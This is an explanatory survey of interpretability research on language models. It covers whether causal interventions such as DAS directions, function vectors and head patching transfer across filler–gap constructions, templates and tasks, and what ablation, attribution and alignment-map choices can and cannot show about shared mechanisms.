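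### Seven filler–gap constructions

In "The bagel, I liked", the object of "liked" comes at the start of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call the displaced phrase a filler and the empty position a gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions also have fillers and gaps, and many linguistic theories hold that they share an underlying structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether language models treat seven of these constructions alike, using three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

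| Construction | First version | Second version | Next word in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop or "him" |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop or "him" |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark or "him" |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | "was" or "him" |
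| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop or "the boy" |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | "was" or "it" |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop or "the boy" |
| *Control: agreement* | The boy that the man liked | The boys that the man liked | "is" or "are" |
| *Control: transitivity* | Yesterday that man ran | Yesterday that man liked | full stop or "him" |

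In the seven constructions, the first version has a filler, so the verb needs no further object, while in the second version the verb still needs one. Each construction came in four variants, in which the filler was a person or a thing and one or two clauses separated it from the gap.

Boguraev and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS direction at every layer and at each position from the filler to the verb. They trained some directions on a single construction and others on all constructions but one. They then measured the change in log odds between the two next words on held-out sentences and, for each position, kept the highest average across layers.

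The agreement control has a similar distance between the relevant words but no filler or gap, so it tests whether the direction affects long-distance relations in general. The transitivity control has the same answer labels as the embedded questions, so it tests whether the direction just makes a full stop more likely than "him". A matched-label control for the date direction could use questions like "Is Paris in France?". If the direction also turns "yes" into "no" there, it encodes the answer rather than the date comparison.

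In single-clause sentences, transfer to held-out constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position. At the verb this is good evidence, because the model predicts different next words after "ran" and "liked", and a direction that only affected those predictions should have worked on the transitivity control too. The transitivity control is much weaker at earlier positions, because the two sentences in a pair don't differ there in any way that predicts the verb. As a result, $d_A \cdot \Delta_B$ averages about zero, and even patching the whole state could hardly have a systematic effect.

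Transfer also depended on animacy, meaning whether the filler was a person or a thing. In the regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, matching animacy raised the change in log odds by about 2.2 at the filler, and including the construction in training raised it by about 1.3. At the verb, matching animacy raised it by about 4.3, while including the construction in training made no significant difference. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if the words also match. But switching from a person to a thing changes "who" to "what" and, in most templates, "him" to "it", so some of the effect at the verb may come from the answer words.

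They then treated the matrix as a network, drew an arrow from one construction to another wherever transfer exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold. Some constructions were *sources*, whose directions worked on many other constructions. Others were *sinks*, where directions from many other constructions worked. Pseudo-clefts, for example, received particularly strong transfer.

Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. In a corpus of 16,622 sentences, they counted 504 relative clauses and 308 embedded questions, but only six pseudo-clefts and six topicalisations. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones tended weakly to send more. However, topicalisation received little transfer though it is rare, and relative clauses sent little though they are common. They attribute both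 exceptions to the linguistic distance between these constructions and the others, and their regressions show more transfer between similar constructions. Support for the frequency account is still limited, because two of the seven constructions are exceptions.

Transfer was weakest across clause boundaries. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", directions from single-clause sentences worked on "who the nurse". This is unsurprising because a model that processes text from left to right has no sign yet of a second clause. Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered only gradually, but was clearly above chance again at "liked".

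### Answer words and new vocabulary

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, point out that some constructions share many more answer words than others. Relative clauses and pseudo-clefts both continue with "was", for example, while the agreement control has almost no answer words in common with any filler–gap construction. Shared answer words could therefore explain some of the gap between real transfer and that control.

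They also tested the same constructions without using a direction. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on a single sentence so that, for example, "I know who the man liked" continued with "him" instead of a full stop. Then they measured whether the model had become more likely to continue "Who the man liked" with "it" instead of "was". The baseline was the matching sentence without a filler, "That the man liked", with the same two continuations. The answer words in training and testing never overlapped.

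In an untrained network, the change did not spread at all. Early in training, up to about step 512, it spread equally to sentences with and without fillers, and mostly followed the overlap in possible answer words. By the end of training, it spread far more to sentences with fillers. This supports the claim that the constructions share something, and the control was stricter than the original study's.

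Rozner and Shain also found substantial sharing between single-clause and two-clause sentences. Their method does not depend on a particular layer, position or direction, so the two results are compatible. The model may represent the filler in a different direction while it processes the intervening clause. A failed transfer is evidence against a shared direction at the layer and position tested, but the families may still share something else.

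Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, retested the seven constructions with several fillers and answer words each, and with a test set that shared no vocabulary with the training set. DAS results varied considerably on the new vocabulary. Patching whole components, which requires no training, gave consistent results and also suggested that the constructions share mechanisms. The evidence for some sharing is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value in a DAS transfer matrix.

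### Less data and more languages

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, which had the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Its training corpus contained about 100 million words, chosen to resemble what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of twelve. They compared main-clause questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is very rare. After 100 million tokens of training, the changes in log odds were as follows:

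| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The topicalisation direction has 80% as much effect on questions as it has on topicalisation, while the question direction has 59% as much effect on topicalisation as it has on questions. We can also compare each direction with the one trained on the test construction. By this measure, the topicalisation direction has 74% of the question direction's effect on questions, and the question direction has 63% of the topicalisation direction's effect on topicalisation. Both measures show stronger transfer from topicalisation, the rarer construction, to questions. Desai and Nair had predicted the opposite, based on the constructions' frequency.

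They suggest that the model's representation of questions may be more specific to that construction. But as the two-dimensional example shows, a direction can pick up features specific to its training family even when the model uses the same representation in both families. The asymmetry also disappeared when the model was trained for longer, which is another reason not to conclude much from it.

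The largest within-construction effects grew steadily during training, from about 0.8 after one million tokens to about 3 after ten million and above 8 from around fifty million. The low starting point suggests that the flexibility of DAS accounts for little of the later effect. Desai and Nair also replicated the animacy effect, though it was smaller, at 0.67.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the matrix to fifteen languages and four models. It covered subject–verb agreement in number, pronoun agreement in gender, and one filler–gap construction. One control kept the sentences but measured unrelated words. After "The man beside the car" or "The men beside the car", for instance, it compared "dog" with "run" instead of "is" with "are". Another control tested each direction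 on the other two phenomena. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls, and it was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

In this study, languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer (the correlation was 0.70 for number, 0.89 for gender and 0.44 for the filler–gap construction). The researchers describe such languages as hubs instead of sources or sinks. In the one model they could check, the amount of training text in a language correlated weakly with how much it acted as a hub for number (0.23) and filler–gap sentences (0.20), but strongly for gender (0.72). Each comparison included only 7 to 13 languages, so none of these correlations is precise. The researchers also caution that DAS doesn't reveal the complete mechanism. For instance, a direction for singular and plural in English would not show how a model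 handles the additional dual form in Arabic.

Transfer can also vary continuously within a single test family. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) took directions from ordinary filler–gap sentences and applied them to sentences with the gap inside one of two joined verb phrases, as in "What did the man go to the shop and buy?". English speakers accept some of these sentences and reject others. The directions had a larger effect on sentences where the model predicted a gap more strongly. An average over the whole family would hide this variation.

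### Function vectors across templates

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty". A function vector makes a model perform such a task when researchers add it to the residual stream of a prompt without examples. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) summarises the original method. Researchers rank attention heads by how far patching each one restores the task in prompts with corrupted examples, then add up the average outputs of the top heads to get the function vector.

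*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a simpler version, the difference between average activations after fifteen correct examples and after fifteen incorrect ones. It covered twelve tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Each template counts as a separate input family here because it changes the form of the question but not its content. The 56 ordered pairs of templates for each task and model gave 4,032 tests of transfer.

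For most tasks, the vectors worked nearly as well on other templates as on the original. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on antonyms was 0.738 on the original template and 0.744 on the others. For plurals, it was 0.845 and 0.887. English-to-Spanish translation had the largest drop, from 0.833 to 0.656. These figures are for the best layer and strength, so they are somewhat inflated.

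Cosine similarity was nearly useless for predicting how well two vectors for the same task would transfer. It is the usual measure of how similar two vectors' directions are, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its correlation with transfer accuracy ranged from −0.199 to 0.126 across the six models. The task a pair came from explained 40% to 59% of the variance in transfer, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

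How well a vector worked on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Most transfer failures therefore came from vectors that worked poorly even on their own template. For example, the vectors for spelling words backwards were among the most similar across templates, but in most models they hardly worked on any template.

Cosine similarity can mislead because it compares two vectors without measuring their effects on the model's answer. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ changes the answer by $w \cdot v$, where $w$ is the answer's sensitivity to each coordinate. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but if the answer depends only on the second coordinate, with $w = (0, 1)$, the first has no effect and the second has an effect of 0.6. Conversely, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that vectors pointing in quite different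 directions can have similar effects.

Larger changes in format are a harder test. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built separate function vectors from open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal.

They then steered Llama 3.1 70B on prompts that mixed antonyms with translation into French. For the word "salty", the antonym vector from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French examples mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words such as "doux", and the vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors evidently encoded the answer format as well as the concept.

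Opiełka and colleagues also used a different criterion, choosing heads whose outputs were similar whenever the concept was the same, whatever the format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. Their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors in the original format, but more consistent across formats. The top twenty heads under each criterion had at most four in common.

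The two studies extract their vectors differently, so they aren't directly comparable. But Nadaf's templates all ask the model to write out the answer, while the multiple-choice format requires a different kind of output. Good transfer between rewordings of a question is therefore weak evidence that a vector will work when the form of the answer changes.

### Heads that do not carry a computation

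A component can pass several of the usual tests and still have no specific effect in a new prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence about an attention head, which form a ladder:

1. *Necessity*: removing the head's output damages performance.
2. *Decodability*: a linear classifier can read task information from the output.
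3. *Ablation reversal*: after removal, restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. *Cross-prompt transfer*: moving the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model favour the answer to the source's computation.

Quirke tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. The patches moved complete head outputs, rather than single directions, between two prompts that belonged to the same broad family but asked for opposite operations.

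On time problems in Qwen, removing the five most selective heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. For the leading head, which is in the first layer, restoring the output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6%. It was therefore plausible that the head passed information to the rest of the model about which operation to perform.

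To test this, Quirke moved its output from prompts that required adding hours into prompts that required subtracting them. For the target "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?", the test and its controls might use the following sources:

| Source of the head's output | Example | What a large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite computation (the test) | 3 hours after 5:00 | The head may carry the operation |
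| Same computation | 2 hours before 9:00 | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer | 1 hour after 1:00 | The effect follows the answer or general context |
| Random change of equal size | None | Any disturbance of that size has an effect |
| The target prompt itself | 3 hours before 5:00 | The patching procedure is faulty |

Quirke concludes that moving the head's output into a subtraction prompt carried over broad context from the source prompt and not the operation. When the source was an addition prompt, the log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, which made it about 3.4 times as likely. When the source also required subtraction, the increase was 1.338, or a factor of about 3.8. That increase must have had another cause, since there was no operation to change, so the first result does not by itself show that the head carries "add". Unrelated distractor answers also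 became more likely.

The other results were similar. Of the nine heads and sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison, eight had passed the first three tests, with the repair coming from the prompt positions. None of the eight passed the fourth. Some had almost no effect, such as 0.001 in log probability, some moved the answer the wrong way, and in others the controls moved it just as much. (The ninth was needed mainly while the model produced its answer, so it was not a candidate for carrying an instruction.)

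A negative result is informative only if the method could have found a positive one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, a known function vector raised Qwen's success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite, and the main experiment required overriding an instruction.

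The second experiment used small transformers trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact state that represented the operation. In that model, the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random change of equal size. The other two runs developed no such state, so they couldn't be used to test the method. The successful run shows that this kind of intervention can override an instruction in a toy model by changing a direction in the residual stream. It doesn't show that the method would detect an operation carried by an attention head in a large model.

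Quirke also tried a residual-stream direction in Qwen, on problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. The direction separated addition from subtraction well, but adding it never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 10.9%. For one of the two switches, the intervention had hardly any effect, so the failure there is weaker evidence.

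Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family, with 25 prompts per family. The main comparison lacks complete confidence intervals. Quirke did not test MLP blocks and says a portable state might exist in components or settings outside the study. The results are therefore compatible with those on filler–gap sentences, where the directions lay in the residual stream and could combine the outputs of many components.

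## Why successful transfer leaves the mechanism open

Some directions transfer, as the filler–gap experiments show. But a patch sets the value along a direction by bypassing the components that normally set it. Two models can therefore respond identically to a patch even if they compute the value differently.

### Three models with the same patching results

Take three small constructed models that answer both date and height questions. In each of them, the projection onto a direction $d$ is +2 when the answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no". The rest of the model multiplies this value by 1.5 to get the lead of "yes" over "no", measured in logits (the scores from which a model calculates the probabilities of tokens). The models differ in what writes the value and what reads it:

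- In model A, head 1 compares both dates and heights and writes the result along $d$. A later head, R, reads the value and turns it into an answer.
- In model B, head 1 writes the result for dates and head 2 writes it for heights. Each outputs zero on the other family. Head R reads the value in both.
- In model C, heads 1 and 2 divide the work as in B, but there is no head R. Here $d$ is the direction along which the model's final matrix scores "yes" above "no", so the value is already the answer.

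When the answer is "yes", its lead over "no" is 1.5 × 2 = 3 logits. After a patch from a "no" prompt, the lead is 1.5 × (−2) = −3. This 6-logit change takes the odds from about 20:1 in favour of "yes" to 20:1 against. The same change occurs for dates and heights in all three models, even when the new value comes from the other family, so the models have the same transfer matrix.

Removing heads by setting their output to zero does produce differences. The table shows the lead of "yes" when "yes" is correct, first for dates and then for heights.

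| Intervention | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Patch along $d$ from a "no" prompt | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |
| Remove head 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Remove head R | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No such head |

Removing head 1 stops model A from comparing heights, but not B or C. To distinguish B from C, researchers have to look at what happens after the value is written, for instance by removing head R.

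Real models are harder to test this way, partly because backup heads can take over when a head is removed. The table also doesn't fully explain how model A works. Head 1 might follow one rule for dates and another for heights, or it might just pass on results from separate earlier components.

### Why separate computations can end up on one direction

Two separate heads can learn to write along the same direction, as they do in model B, even if they have nothing else in common. Once head R reads a particular direction, a second head can influence the answer through R only by changing the value along that direction, so training favors aligning the two heads.

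*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns this idea into a theorem. It considers features, such as "the country is France", that a linear part of the model can recover from the model's state $h(c)$ in every context $c$. That part may be the final matrix, or the matrices that determine what an attention head copies from the positions it attends to. The readout is then $w \cdot h(c)$ for some fixed vector $w$. If two contexts have the same readout, their states can differ only at right angles to $w$, so the information about the feature has to lie along $w$, however the model computed it.

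Most of this conclusion is already in the definition, which requires the same $w$ for every context. If one head reads the result for dates along $w_1$ and another reads the result for heights along $w_2$, the theorem gives no reason for the two directions to coincide. It also constrains only what is read, and leaves open what is written. With $w = (1, 0)$, one family could write $(2, 0)$ and another $(2, 5)$, and the readout would be 2 for both. (The proof splits each state into a relevant and an irrelevant part and treats the split as unique. It is unique only if the relevant part has to lie along $w$.)

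The assumption holds at the output, because a model uses the same final matrix for every prompt. Separate computations that end in the same word must therefore converge there, as in model C. Convergence in earlier layers is plausible but not guaranteed.

Saurez and colleagues tested the influence of the final matrix by replacing it with a small MLP in a two-layer transformer, which they trained on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. With some other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear readout therefore allows a linear representation without requiring one. The experiment supports the argument for the final readout but did not test how heads read from one another. Saurez and colleagues also note that the theorem may not cover features that affect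 where a head attends, since that step is nonlinear.

Another of their experiments suggests how different processes can produce similar directions. A model can identify France from the word "France", but it must recall a fact to identify it from "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, Saurez and colleagues compared each head's output for a country's name with its outputs for such descriptions. In 91.5% of heads, the output for the name was on average more similar to the outputs for descriptions of the same country than to those for descriptions of other countries. This is a modest test, since a head can meet it even if its outputs for a name and a matching description point in fairly different directions.

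### Families that share their answers

Dates and heights have something else in common, which is that the answer is always "yes" or "no". Let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the rows of the final matrix for these words. If we leave normalisation aside, the lead of "yes" at the last state before the output is

$$(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

Patching along this direction gives the base prompt exactly the same lead as the source prompt. The patch works for any two yes/no questions, so its success is not evidence that the questions have anything else in common. The same problem can arise in earlier layers, because a model may compute its answer well before the last layer.

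Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) faced this problem with attention heads in Pythia-410M, in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave the model long strings of symbols, for example 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and measured how changing the counts affected its preference between "yes" and "no". These prompts had no correct answer. They selected eight heads responsible for much of the effect, then removed them while the model performed a task in ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other.

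Removing the heads selected on the symbol task reduced accuracy on the language task by 8.2 percentage points, from about 77%. Removing eight heads selected on the language task reduced it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads from the same layers reduced it by 0.8. The heads from the symbol task therefore matter for both tasks. They might weigh evidence in both, or they might only help to produce "yes" and "no", and Li and colleagues state that they cannot tell which from their comparison.

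Some details point towards the second. The method begins by ranking heads by how much they write along the difference between the two answer words' output directions, so it is likely to select heads that help produce the answer. The results also depended heavily on the choice of answer words. Heads selected for the choice between "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the effect when the answer words were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog", compared with 64% for heads selected specifically for "cat" and "dog". In a wider test with 256 pairs of answer words and four arrangements of the symbols, a fixed set of heads met both thresholds for strong reuse in only 6% of cases.

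Researchers can separate a comparison from its answer by reversing the question. "Is 3 May earlier than 9 June?" and "Is 3 May later than 9 June?" contain the same dates in the same positions but have opposite answers. If the projection onto $d$ has the same sign in both, it follows the chronological order of the dates, and if the sign changes, it follows the answer. Another option is to ask "Which date is earlier?", so that the model has to answer with a date instead of yes or no.

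Another control is to take directions from unrelated questions that have the same answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this control with multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly until they were reworded. At one attention layer, the researchers took the difference in activations between the original and reworded versions and added it to the failing run. This repaired 16 of 37 failures. Directions from other questions with the same correct letter, scaled to the same size, repaired only 10 in 148 attempts, and random directions repaired none. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the question and did not come from a general direction for an answer letter such as "B".

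### When a direction does not transfer

A failed transfer does not show that two families have separate mechanisms. In model A, the same heads process both families, but small changes to the model or the test would make the date direction fail on heights.

One possible cause is scale. Components normalise the state before they use it, so the effect of a value depends on the length of the whole vector. Suppose the vector is four times as long for height questions, and head 1 writes ±8 there instead of ±2. After normalisation, head R receives the same value in both families. Subtracting 4 along $d$ turns +2 into −2 on a date question, which flips the answer. On a height question, it turns +8 into +4, which after normalisation is equivalent to about +1 on a date question, so "yes" still leads by 1.5 logits. Patching in −8 from another height question would have flipped the answer.

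Researchers may also patch at the wrong position, since the model might store the result at the second date in one family but only at the question mark in the other. In filler–gap sentences, for example, transfer dropped at a clause boundary and recovered by the final verb.

The two families may also use different axes. Suppose head R adds up two coordinates, and the result for dates varies along the first while the result for heights varies along the second. Then $d \cdot \Delta$ is zero for heights, so a patch along the date direction has no effect on heights, even though R performs the same operation in both families. A patch along both axes would work. Finally, a backup component may compensate for an intervention in one family but not in the other.

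In other cases the comparison is uneven. In Li and colleagues' symbol experiments, twelve heads selected when the Cs came first reproduced the effect almost exactly when the Bs came first, with a score of 0.958 out of 1. The score in the reverse direction was only 0.129, but that set contained just one head. When every set had eight heads, scores between different arrangements ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so some sets still transferred badly.

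Families can also share a regularity that does not correspond to any one direction. Hu and colleagues used three quantities to predict which rewordings would make a model fail: the correct answer's initial lead, how far the rewording moved the model's state, and how much later layers magnified that change. In Qwen3-32B, a formula fitted on five kinds of rewording also predicted failures on a sixth, with an average AUC-ROC of 0.953. Yet the failures depended heavily on context, since 28 of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure in a later experiment did so under only one of four orders of the answer options. A test of one fixed direction could easily have missed the pattern this formula describes, but the pattern is not enough to show a shared mechanism.

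A failed transfer is more informative if patching the whole state at the same place works in the second family and that family's prompts differ along the direction. Researchers should also try other positions and patch several dimensions at once before concluding that the families share nothing.

### What the evidence leaves undecided

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they want to know (the estimand), the interventions they can perform (the intervention class), and the set of explanations that fit the results equally well (the equivalence class). A quantity is identifiable if all the explanations in the equivalence class agree on its value.

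For the three constructed models, this gives:

| Interventions | Sets that remain | What becomes identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Patching along $d$ | A, B and C together | The size of the effect in each family |
| Also removing head 1 | A; B and C together | Whether both families need head 1 |
| Also removing head R | A; B; C | Whether a separate head reads the value |

Researchers who can only patch along $d$ can conclude that a swap moves the answer by 6 logits, since this is true of all three models, but not that one head writes the value for both families, since that is true only of model A.

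Real networks allow many more alternatives. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. It also found several algorithms that matched the same network, and a single algorithm that matched different subspaces of it. Separate searches on dates and heights might therefore return different subspaces even if either subspace would have worked for both.

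### Alignment maps that fit any network

The number of explanations that fit also depends on how freely researchers may redescribe the model's states. Researchers use an alignment map, a function that translates the states into new coordinates, and then make the swap in those coordinates. In DAS the alignment map is a rotation, but other functions are possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. They assume that:

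1. the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
2. the state at every layer still determines the input;
3. every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly speaking, the map can then identify the inputs from the states, compute the algorithm's answer, and select a state that produces it. The swap gives the right result because the map computed it, regardless of what the network would have done on its own.

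Sutter and colleagues also showed that one can learn such maps in practice. They used the task in which a model has to name the person who receives something, which Pythia-410M began to learn only around training step 3,000. A flexible map, an eight-layer neural network, reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training, even on the initial random weights. Rotations came close to this only in the fully trained model. With a flexible enough map, researchers could presumably also appear to find a variable shared by dates and heights in a network that can compare neither.

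Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept this result. In their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map gives the right control over its answers, but this may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. They give the example of a child who judges whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether these two judgements agree. If the explanation is that the child uses a general procedure for sameness, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, and the explanation is too broad if the child fails.

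A map can support such predictions only if it picks out states that the network uses consistently. Geiger and colleagues think this may partly justify using only linear maps, although they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

Sutter and colleagues' results support the emphasis on new inputs. Their flexible maps worked on unseen sentences but failed when those sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so testing on unseen sentences alone would have missed the problem. The natural test of whether dates and heights share a variable is to try the map on a third kind of comparison that was not used to fit it.

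It also helps to know which swaps fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes looking for groups of inputs within which all swaps work, since overall accuracy doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose half of the swaps are within a family and half are between dates and heights. An accuracy of 50% could mean that all the swaps within a family work and all the others fail, or that both kinds work half the time. Only the first pattern would suggest that each family has a consistent variable of its own.

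Even a linear map can connect two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that changes the output, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates. With this map, Pythia-1B appeared to follow a rule that doesn't exist in English, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The model may use both directions for other purposes, unlike the network of Makelov and colleagues, so the patched state can look quite natural. Such a connection could even transfer to a second family of prompts, provided those prompts also differ along the direction that separates the inputs. The researchers prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

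They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Their map seemed to find this variable. When they swapped in the value from a sum without a carry, for example, the intended result for 27 + 64 changed from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked with high accuracy. But removing the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. Other components may have compensated for the loss, but the model could still add almost perfectly without the variable that the swaps had seemed to reveal.

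## Tracing which attention heads write and read the direction

Models A, B and C differ only in which heads write the value along the direction and which head, if any, reads it, so they responded identically to patches. To tell such models apart, researchers trace the value back to the components that write it and forward to those that read it, separately for each input family, and compare the results.

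### Finding the writers

As noted earlier, the projection is a sum of the components' contributions. With a separate term for each attention head, it becomes:

$$d \cdot h_\ell = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Big( \sum_j d \cdot a_{k,j} + d \cdot m_k \Big)$$

Here $a_{k,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. *Weight Patching* (2026) splits each $m_k$ further into one term per neuron.

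Researchers compute these terms on prompts with opposite answers and take the difference. Suppose four components write along $d$, with these average contributions:

| Component | Dates, "yes" | Dates, "no" | Difference, dates | Difference, heights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Head 3 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP block | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
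| Sum | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Head 1 supplies about 63% of the difference for dates but only 5% for heights, where head 2 supplies 78%. A date direction could still transfer perfectly in this model because the total difference is the same in both families, even though a different head writes most of it in each. Head 3 makes the largest single contribution for dates, but that contribution is the same for both answers, so it carries no information about which date is earlier.

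Each term measures only a head's direct contribution. If head 1 only copies a result from an earlier head, the earlier head may write nothing along $d$, so its term is zero even though head 1 depends on it. To include indirect effects, researchers change a head's output, recompute all later components, and measure the projection again. The two methods can produce quite different rankings of the heads.

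The choice of direction also limits what the method can find. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studied a one-layer model with two heads on a simplified version of the John-and-Mary task. One head mostly raised the scores of both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the incorrect name's. If each effect is one unit, the correct name scores 2 and the incorrect name scores 0. Attribution along "correct minus incorrect" would credit only the second head, although half of the correct name's score comes from the first.

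### Choosing a replacement for a removed head

Researchers then remove the heads suspected of writing the direction to test whether they matter. In zero ablation they set a head's output to zero, and in mean ablation they replace it with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into an average and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part.

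This can change the ranking of heads. In the example above, zero ablation of head 3 adds 3 to the projection on every date prompt. The "yes" prompts go from 2 to 5 and the "no" prompts from −2 to 1, so the model answers "yes" to all of them. Zero ablation of head 1 gives projections of 0.5 and −1, which leaves both answers correct, so head 3 ranks above head 1 by lost accuracy. Mean ablation of head 3 has no effect, while mean ablation of head 1 shrinks the gap between the "yes" and "no" projections from 4 to 1.5.

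Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation to study the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 Small. They averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the task's own sentences would have kept whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that one name is repeated. Similarly, replacing an activation with its average over general text, rather than over date questions, removes the information that the prompt is a date question.

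Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that zero can be far from neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false counterpart. The neutral value is the midpoint, 4. They measure a replacement value $v$ on the scale

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the counterpart's activation minus the statement's own. The statement's own activation is at $\lambda = 1$, the midpoint at 0, and the counterpart's activation at −1. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -4$, a greatly exaggerated version of the signal for "false". For the false statement it gives $\lambda = 4$, so the supposed removal strengthens the original signal. The mean of a balanced set of prompts is close to neutral on average, but not for every pair.

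The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for a set of maths problems from Llama-3.1-8B, and found average drops of 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. But in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. Running both is worthwhile, and a head whose importance depends on the method warrants caution.

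### Backup components

Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is, because other heads may compensate. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads that do much of this copying when the name movers are removed.

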